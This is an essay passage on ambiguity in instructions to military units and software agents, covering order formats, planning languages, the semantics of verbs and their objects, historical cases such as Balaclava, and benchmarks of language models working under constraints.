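The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published a coalition version of BML as a standard in 2014, then developed C2SIM to replace it. The name refers to the exchange of information between command and control (C2) systems and simulators. TNO's *C2SIM Specification*, a project page from the Dutch research organisation, lists the 2020 editions of two documents, the main standard and an extension for land operations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence modelling and simulation standards profile* has included both since October 2020.

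C2SIM begins with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things a message can mention and the relations between them. A core ontology holds the most general terms, and extensions add military and land-warfare terms. Software converts the ontology into a schema, a machine-readable template for messages. TNO uses the schema to generate program code and to validate the messages that systems exchange. This validation can catch a missing entry or a task code that the schema doesn't list.

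TNO describes the standard as specifying "the 'what', not the 'how'", meaning that it leaves message transport and each system's inner workings to the builders. That is sensible when many countries have to connect software they already own. But it leaves the problem that Tolk and colleagues described in 2009 largely unsolved, because two simulators can both accept a valid order to secure a bridge and still treat the night patrol differently.

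*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes operation orders as entirely text and proposes that a language model extract the tasks from them. The model would also identify implied tasks, which nobody has assigned but which the mission requires. The paper's example is "Secure Route 00 to enable seizure of Objective Area 00". This task has a defined verb and a purpose, but no superior wrote it. The glossary defines "secure" but doesn't determine which verb to use. The model would have made that choice itself, and "control", which also rules out enemy movement, might have been better for a route.

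### Forms for prompts and agents

Software researchers have begun to write similar forms for instructions to language models. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CNL-P, a controlled natural language for prompts. The writer defines an agent in labelled blocks for its role, constraints, data types and variables, and a "worker" with inputs, outputs and a sequence of numbered commands. Three of the four kinds of command have fairly definite meanings: calling an outside program, asking the user for input and displaying a message. The fourth, the general command, is just the word COMMAND followed by any English description, so the meaning of a verb like "summarise" or "archive" remains as open as in an ordinary prompt.

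Regular blocks make automatic checking possible. In one example, a fitness agent passes a user's details, including the region code "JP", to a diet-planning function that accepts only five other codes. The project's checking tool found the mismatch, but the language model GPT-4o missed it in several attempts and flagged a correct line instead. Over 47 test cases, the tool was right every time, while GPT-4o gave both the correct place and the correct reason in 36 (76.6 per cent). The comparison favours the tool, because the researchers modelled the cases on errors that compilers catch in program code. Such errors do occur in plans, though, so a program that never misses them and needs little computation is still useful.

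The grammar made less difference to how well models performed. Xing and colleagues gave five models 50 questions from each of six tasks, once with plain instructions and once with the same instructions in CNL-P, and accuracy was comparable. The models had no trouble with the unfamiliar format, even without an explanation of it. But the tasks had standard answers, such as multiple-choice questions on law and probability, so the experiment could hardly show whether CNL-P helps when the instruction itself is unclear.

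The fitness agent also has a constraint to share "only safe and verified health tips". This is valid CNL-P, because the grammar allows any description in that position. Type checking can't determine whether a two-day fast is safe, or who has to verify a tip before the agent shares it. On an established scale for controlled languages, Xing and colleagues rate their language three out of five for precision and five out of five for expressiveness. The two scores are related, because a language that lets people express anything they could express in English also lets them express vague things.

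A grammatically correct command can also use the wrong verb. Xing and colleagues use a language model to convert ordinary prompts into CNL-P. One of their examples is a prompt for a do-it-yourself expert that ends with a request for help in creating an outdoor seating area. The converter turned this request into a DISPLAY command, so an agent that obeyed it literally would show users their own question. Xing and colleagues attribute the conversion's low score to the lack of detail in the original prompt. They may be right, but the DISPLAY command still fits the CNL-P grammar.

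*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) takes a numbered plan in free English and reserves even fewer words, only six. IF, GOTO and FORALL control which steps happen and in what order. The prefixes LLM, PYTHON and TOOL determine whether a language model, newly written code or an existing program performs a step. The researchers included FORALL because they had noticed that models told to do something for every item in a set usually do it for only some. RunAgent therefore creates a separate sub-step for each item.

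These keywords have precise meanings, but the words next to them may not be precise. In "IF the customer is inactive, close the account", RunAgent treats IF as a programmer would expect, but a language model judges whether the customer is inactive. With FORALL, a language model may have to work out which items are on the list.

RunAgent also derives a list of constraints from the task at the start, checks each step's output against those that apply, and repeats the step if the output fails. The researchers compared RunAgent with GPT-4o, the model it uses. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

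| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o told to follow a plan | RunAgent with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 58.3 | 46.9 | 81.1 |
| Trip planning | 3.07 | 6.69 | 14.73 |
| Statistics | 72.22 | 70.83 | 80.56 |
| Calculus | 70.73 | 65.85 | 78.05 |
| Differential equations | 50 | 42 | 62 |

GPT-4o did worse on four of the five tests when it had a plan to follow. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that it read the plan as a whole instead of carrying out its steps in order. RunAgent, which enforces the steps, did better on all five. On calendar scheduling it still reached 75.4 per cent with the constraint checks switched off, so the checks account for only a small part of the gain. None of the experiments removes keywords such as FORALL, so it is unclear how much they contribute. The design also can't make up for a weak model. On trip planning, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.75 per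 cent without such a system.

RunAgent also lets a user supply a "fact" that fixes how to read a word. The researchers' example is "day", which may mean 24 hours, only the daylight hours, or any part of a day. These facts go to the part of the system that checks constraints and do not directly influence the executor, which carries out the plan. If the executor takes "day" to mean daylight, the user's definition reaches it only when a check fails and the reason is passed to the next attempt. After a set number of failures, RunAgent has a language model produce an answer and moves on without further checks, so the user's definition can be lost in cases where the executor repeatedly misread the word.

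### Requests that do not fit the form

Other designers leave no free English in the form. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the usual language for automated planning programs. An expert writes a "domain" that lists the types of object, the facts that can hold of them and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards. An action called "load" means the change from its preconditions to its effects, whatever "load" means elsewhere. A goal is a statement about the facts that should hold at the end, so users can't ask for anything the domain has no words for. Classical planning also assumes that actions have predictable results and that the program can observe everything, so borderline cases do not arise.

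Language models now translate people's requests into such languages, and Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested what happens when no translation exists. They collected 90 goals, many of them instructions for testing video games, from employees of their company. More than half came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL. Only 45 of the goals, such as "Eliminate bot b1", could be expressed in the domains provided. The rest, such as "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun", could not. The researchers explained in their prompt why a goal might be inexpressible and told the models to report any such goal.

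Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92 to 96 per cent of the goals. Each still wrote formal goals for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests, for a total of 18 failures in 270 attempts, or about 7 per cent. Such failures were frequent with an earlier version of the prompt, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by adding examples of why a goal might not be expressible. Newer models may well do better, but the more lasting lesson is that models make this mistake far less often when the prompt describes in detail when to refuse.

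Reviewers can easily miss this kind of mistake. If a translator drops "with a shotgun", the remaining goal is still valid PDDL and a planner will carry it out. The request "build an army of 5 tanks" was deliberately ambiguous because the game has both pulse tanks and hover tanks. A goal of five pulse tanks would be precise, but the tester might have wanted hover tanks. Even requests that count as translatable can lose part of their meaning. "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" is one of these, but the goal clause that the models had to write describes only a final state, so it can't express speed.

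People who write in a closed vocabulary have long had to change their messages to fit it. Galvin tells how Admiral Nelson wanted to signal "England confides" before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. "Confides" was not in the navy's code book and would have needed a flag for every letter, so the signals officer suggested "expects", which turned an expression of trust into a demand. The officer told Nelson about the change before sending the signal, so Nelson had a chance to object. If a translating model substitutes the nearest available goal without notifying the user, the user has no chance to object.

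### An entry for "archive"

The same steps apply to office work. Suppose a company writes a glossary for a software agent that maintains its databases, and the entry for "archive" reads: "Copy each selected record from a live database to an archive, confirm that the copy matches the original, and then remove the original from the live database."

This definition is useful because it lets the reviewer and the executor settle some ambiguities by reading one sentence. Archiving a message in an email program often only removes it from the inbox, and some people say "archive" when they mean "make a backup" or even "get rid of". Under the company's entry, an agent that makes backups and leaves the originals in place has not archived anything, and neither has one that deletes records without copying them.

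The company then gives the verb a frame. A manager types "archive old customer records", and the software sorts the four words into slots.

| Slot | What may go in it | The manager's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A named employee | Blank, though the login supplies it |
| Agent | A named system | Blank |
| Records | A description of the records to move | "Old customer records" |
| Source | A live database | Blank |
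| Destination | An archive | Blank |
| Start | A date and time | Blank |
| Keep until | A date, or "indefinitely" | Blank |
| Purpose | A short statement | Blank |

A strict program would return the form and ask for the rest. The manager would probably find this tiresome, so the company might let a language model complete the form instead. The model could take the agent, the source and the destination from the company's settings, enter the current time as the start, and set the retention period to seven years because many companies keep records that long. To identify the records, it might write a database query that selects every customer whose last order is more than two years old.

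The completed form goes to a reviewer, who cannot tell from the form alone which entries came from the manager and which from the model, unless the designers include a record of who filled each slot. The manager never mentioned two years, for example, but the form has no blanks, the verb has an official definition, and the query will return the same records every time it runs.

The query may also select the wrong kind of thing. "Old customer records" can mean old records about customers or records about old customers. On the first reading, the agent should archive the 2015 invoices of a customer who placed an order yesterday. On the second, it should leave them alone if "old customers" means inactive ones, but may have to archive them if it means the ones who have been with the company longest.

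## Objects and boundaries

A company's reviewer and its software agent can agree on the glossary's definition of "archive" and still disagree about whether the agent has archived the old customer records, because they differ on which records the job includes. Linguists have studied how a noun can affect a verb in this way, and their work helps explain why some glossary verbs depend on their objects much more than others.

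### How the object measures the action

With many verbs, the action works through its object bit by bit. Rothstein (2001), in *What are Incremental Themes?*, quotes an example from the linguist David Dowty. A father who has told his son to mow the lawn can judge progress an hour later much better by looking at the grass than by looking at his son. If the grass is all tall, the son has not started, and if it is all short, he has finished. Dowty calls the lawn the "incremental theme" of the mowing.

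Manfred Krifka, another linguist, gave the idea a mathematical form. Each part of a sandwich has its own stage of the eating, and each stage of the eating has its own part of the sandwich, so the eating ends when no part is left. For this to give a definite end, the noun phrase must also fix a quantity. Krifka calls a phrase *X* quantized if nothing it applies to has a smaller part that it also applies to:

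∀*x*∀*y* [*X*(*x*) ∧ *X*(*y*) → ¬(*y* < *x*)]

Here *y* < *x* means that *y* is a proper part of *x*. "Three apples" is quantized, because no proper part of three apples is itself three apples. "Apples" is not quantized, because a few apples taken from a heap are still apples. English speakers follow this distinction without noticing it when they say that John ate three apples *in* an hour but ate apples *for* an hour.

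"Old customer records" is the same kind of phrase as "apples". An agent that moves 50 of 4,000 such records has literally archived old customer records, and the wording gives it no reason to continue. People normally take an instruction like this to mean all of them, but the manager did not write "all". RunAgent's FORALL keyword is meant to make this explicit.

Specifying the quantity does not help if the object has an unclear edge. If a lawn fades into a rough verge, a father and son can agree on what "mow" means, look at the same grass, and still disagree about whether the son has finished.

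This account does not fit every verb. Rothstein points out that people rarely repair a computer one piece at a time. They try various things until one succeeds, and then the whole machine works. Clothes in a washing machine all become clean together. Someone reading *War and Peace* may go back and reread chapter 1, so that one part of the book corresponds to two stages of the reading. Rothstein concludes that actions like repairing and washing end when a change of state is complete, whether or not the change spreads through the object part by part.

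The extent of the object matters most for verbs whose action has to cover it, such as "mow", "search", "clear" and "archive". When Unit A secures Bridge 4, by contrast, it protects the bridge until someone relieves the unit, so the size of the bridge determines how much Unit A has to protect but not when the job ends.

### Clearing everything above a certain size

"Clear" behaves much like "mow", except that its object can be either a place or the things in it. Alexiadou and Anagnostopoulou's *Manner vs. Result Complementarity in Verbal Alternations* gives an example in which Henry can clear dishes from the table or clear the table of dishes. The US Army's definition includes both, since the unit must eliminate all enemy forces within an assigned area. A unit can make progress with the area without making progress with the enemy. A company that has searched nine of a village's ten streets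 may have met nobody, because all the defenders are in the tenth. If it reports that the village is 90 per cent clear, the figure is correct for the ground but not for the enemy forces, none of which have been eliminated. Enemy soldiers can also slip back into a searched street, and then the company has to clear it again.

The Army defines the area to be cleared fairly well. On a map, the bar across the arrows in the symbol for "clear" shows how far the unit should advance and how wide an area it should clear. It is harder to define which enemy forces the unit must eliminate. Eliminating all of them takes thorough reconnaissance and a lot of time. If the commander sets a size limit instead, as paragraph B-17 allows, the clearing force watches the smaller groups while the rest of the unit goes around them.

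Suppose a commander orders a company to clear a village of enemy forces larger than ten soldiers. Because of the size limit, the company can finish without removing a straggler in a cellar or two snipers with a radio, and nobody has to decide whether they amount to "organized resistance".

But the company still has to know what counts as one force. Twelve soldiers in three neighbouring houses, four in each, could be one force above the limit or three below it. Ordinary nouns have the same problem. Rothstein, in *The Semantics of Count Nouns*, describes a square field where a different person built the fence on each side. People can say that one fence encloses the field or that four do, depending on what matters to them at the time. Whether the soldiers are one force might depend on a shared commander, a shared radio net or the distance between the houses, and these criteria can give different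 answers.

The answer can also change during the operation. As Rothstein notes, a customer can buy two bunches of flowers and deliver them as one bunch. Similarly, a company can bypass three groups of four soldiers at noon, and those groups can combine into a force of twelve that night.

"Larger" needs a measure as well. If the limit is "larger than a platoon", going by unit names can mislead, because an enemy platoon that has lost most of its soldiers is still called a platoon. A headcount is easier to apply but may not reflect what the commander cares about, because two soldiers with an anti-tank missile may be able to stop a column. For a related decision, the Army uses combat power. A commander generally won't bypass an enemy force if holding it in place would take more than a third of the unit's combat power. This measure is closer to the commander's concern, but estimating combat power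 takes far more judgement than counting soldiers.

The size limit does not resolve doubtful cases of "enemy", such as armed men whom nobody has yet identified as hostile. It may even add one, because an automatic gun that the defenders left running has no soldiers to count, yet few people would call the village clear while it was still firing.

The verb's object can also determine which sense applies. The Army defines "clear" separately for engineers, who clear an obstacle by removing it completely, usually behind the leading troops and not under fire. "Clear the minefield" must have this sense, but "Clear Route 7" might mean driving off ambushers or lifting mines. The verb is ambiguous whenever its object fits both senses, a problem the Army could easily have avoided by using two verbs.

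### "The guns" at Balaclava

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British Light Brigade charged a Russian battery at the far end of a valley near Balaclava, although their commander-in-chief, Lord Raglan, had wanted them to go somewhere else. Of the about 670 men who took part, roughly 110 died and 160 were wounded.

That morning the Russians had taken four forts from Britain's Turkish allies, along with nine English guns. Raglan, watching from high ground, believed the Russians were removing the guns and sent a note to Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander. Hansard's *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*, the official record of a House of Lords debate, contains the text. Raglan wanted the cavalry to "advance rapidly to the front", follow the enemy, and try to stop them "carrying away the guns".

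The meaning of "the guns" was obvious from Raglan's hill, but Hibbert (1961) explains in *The Destruction of Lord Raglan* that the cavalry in the valley could not see what Raglan saw. Lucan told the House of Lords that he had asked Captain Nolan, who brought the note, where to attack and what to do. Nolan pointed down the valley and replied, "there are your guns!"

The phrase "the guns" was ambiguous rather than vague, because Raglan knew which guns he meant and could have said so. Lucan referred to the forts by number when he described the battle to the Lords. Defining "prevent" or "carry away" would not have sent the cavalry to the right place, but writing "the guns in forts 1, 2 and 3" probably would have.

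The verbs caused disagreement too. In a letter that Hansard also prints, Raglan complained that Lucan had treated the note as an order to attack at all hazards, although it did not contain the word "attack". Raglan said that the note repeated an earlier order to recover the heights, while Lucan insisted that the two orders were unconnected. Both men were defending their reputations, so neither is a neutral witness to how clear the words seemed on the day. Berkeley, a member of Parliament whose speech appears in Hansard's *Case of the Earl of Lucan*, thought that nothing could have been clearer than the note and drew attention to the word "follow". Official definitions of "advance", "follow" and "attack" might have given Lucan better grounds for refusing to charge. But even a perfect definition of "follow" would have helped him little, because he could not see anyone to follow.

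The earlier order had a different defect. According to Lucan, the original had a full stop before "Advance on two fronts", which made those words an instruction to the cavalry. Raglan's copy had no full stop, so the infantry were to advance on two fronts. The verb was the same in both versions. A form with a slot for who carries out each task would have exposed the difference.

Lucan also told the Lords that Raglan was mistaken and that the Russians were not carrying the guns away. If Lucan was right, a better description of the guns would have kept the Light Brigade out of the valley, but the order would still have sent it to stop a removal that was not happening.

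### Sharp lines and spreading effects

Modern armies deal with Raglan's problem partly by marking lines and areas on shared maps. The US Army has a large set of "control measures", standard lines and areas with rules attached. One of them is the restrictive fire area in paragraph A-98. Units must coordinate with the headquarters that set up the area before firing into it in ways that exceed stated restrictions, such as a ban on unguided munitions. The headquarters usually places the area on identifiable terrain and defines it by grid or by a radius in metres from a centre point.

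A radius gives an area a sharp boundary. If the radius is 500 metres, a shell that lands 499 metres from the centre is inside the area and one that lands 501 metres from it is outside. An observer may misjudge the distance, but that is a matter of missing information rather than vagueness.

Paragraph A-99 describes the restrictive fire line, which a commander draws between two friendly forces that are moving towards each other. Neither fires *nor their effects* may cross it without coordination. The line can be as exact as the circle, but "effects" has no exact boundary. Suppose a shell bursts 200 metres short of the line, a few fragments fly across, and dust then drifts over and blinds a friendly tank crew for ten minutes. The fragments are surely effects. The dust may be one too, since the Army warns in the same appendix that dust and debris from artillery can prevent other weapons from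 firing. But dust thins gradually, and the paragraph gives no density at which it stops being an effect. A battery may therefore be unable to tell whether it has complied, even if all its shells stay on its own side of the line.

The definition of the restrictive fire area avoids this problem because it covers only fires a unit delivers into the area. It is easier to apply but gives less protection to people just inside the edge. A commander who wanted a sharper fire line could forbid aiming within 400 metres of it. Every battery could follow that rule, but it would prevent some harmless shots and still let smoke drift across from farther away.

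The Army also wants fire lines on identifiable terrain because a driver can see a river but not a grid line. However, a line along a river is only as exact as the river's edge, which moves with the water level.

### Where a wood ends

Bennett, Mallenby and Third (2008) point out that words such as "river" and "lake" have no clear boundaries, because people separate these features from surroundings that vary continuously. "Forest" is an even better example. *Classification, Individuation and Demarcation of Forests* (Gómez Álvarez and Bennett, 2017) cites a survey that found more than 600 definitions of the word.

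Some of the disagreement is about thresholds, such as how many trees a forest needs, and some is about which property matters. Some definitions go by land cover, meaning what grows there, and others by land use, meaning what people do with the land. A plantation that foresters have just felled and intend to replant is a forest by use but not by cover, and choosing a different threshold for tree density would not settle that disagreement.

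Even an exact threshold can leave the result open. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts land as forest only if trees cover at least 10 per cent of it. Gómez Álvarez and Bennett illustrate a case where this test is applied to each square of a grid, and moving the grid changes the result from none of the land counting as forest to most of it. If the squares are small enough, a single tree can count as a forest. Whoever sets a threshold must therefore also choose the area over which to measure it.

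Gómez Álvarez and Bennett separate three questions that definitions often fail to distinguish: whether something counts as a forest, how many forests there are, and where each one ends. People can often answer one without the others. For example, they can count mountains by counting peaks that rise far enough above the surrounding ground, without deciding where the foot of any mountain is.

They also built a program that groups trees on a map. The user chooses which plants count as trees, how close together they must be, and how many make a forest. When the researchers counted thorn bushes as trees, two forests merged into one. They also raised the minimum number of trees, and a third forest disappeared. The same choices arise for other objects in plans.

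| Object | Does it count? | How many are there? | Where does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Does a felled plantation count? | Does a road divide it into two? | Do scattered trees at the edge belong to it? |
| Enemy force | Do unidentified armed men count? | Are twelve soldiers in three houses one force? | Does a driver waiting outside the village belong to it? |
| Bridge | Does a large culvert count? | Are two spans that meet on an island one bridge? | Do the approach roads belong to it? |
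| Customer record | Does a quotation that led to no sale count? | Are two accounts of one person one customer? | Do attached emails belong to it? |

An unclear edge does not always matter. Gómez Álvarez and Bennett use supervaluation semantics, which treats a vague word as having many acceptable precise meanings and looks for statements true on all of them. Suppose a company must clear a wood and leaves an enemy platoon in the middle. The platoon is in the wood wherever a reasonable person draws the edge, so the company has failed. Its failure would be in doubt only if the enemy left behind were an outpost among the scattered trees at the side. A reviewer can safely approve "clear the wood" if nothing important is likely to be near the edge.

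Philosophers disagree about whether places themselves are vague or only their names. Varzi (2001), in *Vagueness in Geography*, argues that no mountain is vague. On his view, many exact pieces of land could be Everest, and speakers have not chosen among them. If Varzi is right, a commander who draws a line round a wood makes a choice that nobody had made before, and no survey could show that the line is in the wrong place, though it could still be a bad choice for the operation. Those who think the wood itself has a fuzzy edge can use the same line, so the dispute makes little difference to a plan.

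### The ends of Bridge 4

People usually find it easier to say where a manufactured object ends than where a natural one does. Gómez Álvarez and Bennett give cups and tables as examples, although they admit people could argue about whether a loose glass top is part of a table. A bridge's boundary is harder to identify than a cup's because the bridge joins a road at both ends. For centuries, courts have had to decide where bridges end to determine who must pay for repairs.

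Under an English statute from the reign of Henry VIII, a county that had to repair a bridge also had to repair 300 feet of road at each end. In 1863, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court quoted an English judge, Lord Ellenborough, who thought the statute defined a limit that had perhaps been uncertain before. *Part IV Maintenance of Highways* (2017), a text of current English legislation, keeps the same distance, requiring people who must maintain certain old bridges to also maintain the approaches for 100 yards from each end.

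In an 1892 Vermont case, Judge Rowell wrote that no fixed distance applied in the United States, so a jury had to decide from the facts where a bridge ended. A horse had fallen to its death over a retaining wall near the end of a bridge, and the defendant claimed that the wall belonged to a neighbouring road. Rowell largely approved the trial court's test, under which the bridge included whatever was necessary to connect it to the highway and make it accessible and useful. But he sent the case back because the trial court had not let witnesses explain whether the wall helped to support the bridge.

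The English rule is easy to apply, but Parliament chose the distance to divide repair bills. An enemy tank 150 yards from Bridge 4 is beyond the limit but could easily destroy the bridge. The American test suits Unit A better, because a convoy has to reach the bridge to use it. Its weakness is the word "necessary", which could include the approach road as far as the next junction.

A distance also needs a starting point. The wooden part of the Vermont bridge extended past its stone abutment, so a spot five feet from the end of the bridge was well onto the retaining wall. The two sides disagreed about which spot the written notice of the accident described.

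Borrowing a definition from another field can make matters worse. English highway law treats a bridge as including its abutments but not the highway it carries, which makes sense in legislation that deals with highways separately. A unit that used this definition at Bridge 4 could let the enemy crater the road surface and still claim that the bridge was unharmed.

The commander could instead write "Bridge 4, including its roadway, piers and abutments, and the approach road for 200 metres beyond each abutment". This leaves out the riverbed, an omission that affects some parts of the Army's definition of "secure" but not others. If enemy divers bring down a pier with a charge placed on the riverbed, Unit A has failed whether or not the riverbed counts as part of the bridge, because the enemy has destroyed part of the bridge itself. But enemy soldiers who camp on the dry riverbed under the span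 occupy Bridge 4 only if the riverbed is part of it.

### What numbers and maps can settle

Plans should refer to many objects by number, and to many places by coordinates. Database rows, guns with serial numbers, buildings on a site plan and plots in a land register are separate and fairly stable, and somebody keeps a list of them. An instruction that refers to the list leaves very little doubt about which objects it covers.

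"Bridge 4", however, is already an identifier. It specifies which bridge Unit A must secure, but not how much of the road and river to include, so the order also needs a line on a map. In an order to clear a forest, a line can replace the word "forest", so the company does not need to know what counts as one. The company can then tell where its task ends, although the line may leave out a few trees where the enemy is hiding, and someone will have to redraw it if it proves unsuitable.

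Numbers and maps help with objects that people can list or outline before the action starts. Neither works for an enemy force that nobody has found yet, since it may split up or merge with another force before anyone finds it. People also can't list the effects of a shell before firing it.

Each of the old customer records has a number, so anyone can check whether a particular record is among the 4,212 that the model's query might return. But the numbers don't settle whether the manager meant old records or inactive customers, and the register may list the same customer twice. A firm that changed its name, for example, may have one customer number with only old orders and another in daily use. The query would then archive part of a current customer's history.

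The list also goes out of date. Suppose the reviewer approves it on Monday, an inactive customer places an order on Wednesday, and the agent runs on Friday. If the agent works from the approved list, it will archive the records of a customer who is active again. Rerunning the query would avoid this, but the agent may then archive records that the reviewer never saw because they passed the two-year limit after Monday.

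## Conditions, duration and exceptions

A map can show how much of Bridge 4 to protect, but not how long Unit A must stay there. The U.S. Army requires commanders to state a duration, as either a time or an event, when they assign any of four tactical mission tasks: interdict, neutralize, retain or secure (FM 3-90, paragraphs B-46, B-52, B-55 and B-56).

Verbs such as "seize" and "clear" need no stated end, but "secure" and "retain" don't specify when a unit should stop. "Control" doesn't either, yet the Army does not ask for a duration with that verb. The Army is inconsistent about "fix", which means preventing an enemy from moving. The core definition includes "a specific period", while the commentary says only that the task "usually" has a time constraint.

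A stated duration can settle disputes. The Army notes that a neutralized target may become effective again once the enemy repairs the damage. Suppose a unit knocks out a radar, and the radar's crew has it working again two hours later. If the order was to neutralize the radar for six hours, the unit must strike again, but if the order gave no duration, the unit could reasonably report success.

Schade and Hieb's 2006 grammar for Battle Management Language makes the end time optional, so it would not flag a missing duration. "Unit A secures Bridge 4" can therefore be well formed even though it lacks the duration the Army requires. Designers could make the end time compulsory for the four verbs, but a vague phrase such as "until the situation improves" would still meet that requirement.

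Ending a task at a set time and ending it at an event each have drawbacks. Suppose Unit A has to keep a bridge usable for a convoy due at noon on Friday. "Until 1800 on Friday" has no borderline cases, but it lets the unit leave at 1801 while the convoy is stuck ten kilometres away. "Until the convoy has crossed" is closer to what the commander wants, but it is unclear whether the convoy has crossed when two of its forty trucks have broken down and may arrive the next morning. A commander could write "until the convoy commander reports that the convoy has crossed, or until 1800 on Sunday if no report arrives". This is longer, but Unit A can tell when to leave without deciding how many trucks must cross.

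### When one task ends another

The Army's example of a time constraint, in paragraph B-36, is to "fix the enemy reserve force until OBJECTIVE FALON is secured". Suppose Unit B has to fix the reserve while Unit C secures Falon. Unit B's task then ends when Unit C has completed a task defined by a different verb, so any doubt about what "secure" means is also a doubt about when Unit B may stop.

Falon might count as secured as soon as Unit C can keep the enemy from occupying it and from hitting it with direct or observed fire, or only when the place is "safe enough" to build combat power there, which could be hours later. If unobserved shells are still landing, Unit B could justify either staying or going, because the Army's statements about such fire conflict. Unit C's order must also have a duration, and a pedantic reader could say that Unit C has not secured Falon until that duration is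 over.

The two tasks may also depend on each other. If the enemy reserve is the main threat to Falon, then Falon is secure only while Unit B holds the reserve in place. Presumably the commander expects Unit C to have dug in and be able to repel the reserve alone by the time Unit B stops, but the order doesn't include that condition.

Conditions for starting a task have the same problem. In "follow and assume", one force trails another and takes over its mission if the lead force "cannot continue". The Army gives losses to the enemy as one possible reason but doesn't specify how many are enough. A lead battalion that has lost a third of its vehicles may be able to continue slowly, and its commander may be reluctant to admit that it can't.

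The Army has sharper conditions elsewhere. A trigger line is a line on the ground used to decide when a unit opens fire, for example when a certain number of enemy vehicles have crossed it. Commanders can also make the decision themselves and start the engagement by firing their own weapon. In paragraph B-14, a force that fixes an enemy while others go around it continues "until ordered to rejoin" them. People can usually agree on whether a shot has been fired or an order given. "Until Unit C's commander reports Falon secured" would work the same way. Unit C's commander still has to judge whether the vague word "secured" applies, and may judge badly, but Unit B no longer has to make a separate judgement.

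### Exceptions that nobody listed

Some instructions apply until a certain time, with exceptions. Paragraph A-97 defines a no-fire area as one into which a commander prohibits fires or their effects, perhaps to protect displaced civilians, forward observers or a cultural monument. The Army gives two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area may approve fires case by case, and a friendly force may defend itself against a positively identified enemy that attacks it from inside the area.

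As worded, the self-defence exception covers only the force under attack. If an enemy machine gun inside the area pins down one patrol and only a neighbouring patrol has a clear shot, the neighbour is not defending *itself*. An enemy observer inside the area who directs artillery located outside it may or may not count as engaging anyone. The exception also does not mention an enemy who starts shooting the civilians whom the area exists to protect. The Army could add all three cases to the list, but a reader could still find others that it does not cover.

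In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example is a rule for crossing a river by rowboat. The boat must have unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and people can still think of others. McCarthy also imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who suggests walking to a bridge that nobody has mentioned and, when told there is no bridge, suggests a helicopter. When shown the correct solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

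McCarthy's remedy is to stop listing. The rule becomes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the reasoner assumes that nothing does unless the known facts require it. In logical form, if *A*(*P*) stands for the known facts about a property *P*, then for any property Φ:

*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* [Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)] → ∀*x* [*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*)]

This means that if Φ fits all the known facts about *P*, and everything with Φ also has *P*, then nothing else has *P*. Let *P* mean "prevents the use of the boat" and let Φ be true of nothing. If no known fact requires an obstacle, Φ fits the facts, and it follows that nothing prevents the use of the boat. If someone reports a leak, Φ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added.

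Glossary compilers could use the same structure. An entry could include the phrase "unless something prevents it", with a separate list of known obstacles that people extend as they learn of more. McCarthy does this for moving blocks, where the obstacles include another block on top. The definition stays short, but the reasoner may wrongly assume that there are no other obstacles. McCarthy says that this assumption is a rule of inference in a puzzle, because everyone accepts that the puzzle mentions everything relevant, but only a conjecture at a real river crossing.

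Hart made a similar point about rules in *The Concept of Law*. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may have to break that promise in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill. Nobody could list every such exception, but Hart denied that this leaves people free to ignore promises: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Such rules are called defeasible, a term that Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, traces to an earlier paper by Hart.

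Holton points out in *The Exception Proves the Rule* that these exceptions do not arise from vagueness or open texture. The promise to the friend may be a perfectly clear example of a promise, so a better definition of "promise" would not help. Similarly, even a verb glossary that removed every borderline case would leave cases in which the verb plainly applies but the executor should not act.

Hart does not explain how to complete the "unless", and Holton sees a dilemma. A full list of exceptions would contradict Hart's claim that no such list is possible, but "keep your promises unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Holton proposes adding a condition, called "That's it", to every rule. It holds when no other true rule supersedes the original one. A rule supersedes another if it has more specific conditions and gives an incompatible verdict, as "killing in self-defence is not wrong"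 does with "killing is wrong". The condition is not trivial, since people often reach wrong conclusions by overlooking a relevant fact.

But an executor cannot check it by going through a list. Holton accepts this and says that such rules help judges test a first reaction and justify a decision to others, but are not a decision procedure. A software agent needs a check it can run before it acts. McCarthy's assumption provides one, but the agent may miss an exception that is not in its facts.

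### What one extra sentence costs a model

Even a clear exception is useful only if the executor can follow it. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two standard types of planning problem. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and in CoinCollector, an agent walks through a house to find a coin. The researchers wrote 100 constraints for each type, about 16 words long on average, and paired each constraint with one problem. A constraint could change the starting position or the goal, or restrict the actions or situations along the way. A program checked whether each plan worked. The table gives the percentage of correct plans when models wrote the plans directly.

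| Model | BlocksWorld | BlocksWorld with a constraint | CoinCollector | CoinCollector with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 | 8 | 76 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the effect as halving performance, but Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model overall, lost about two fifths of its performance. All these models are about a year old or older, and current ones may lose much less.

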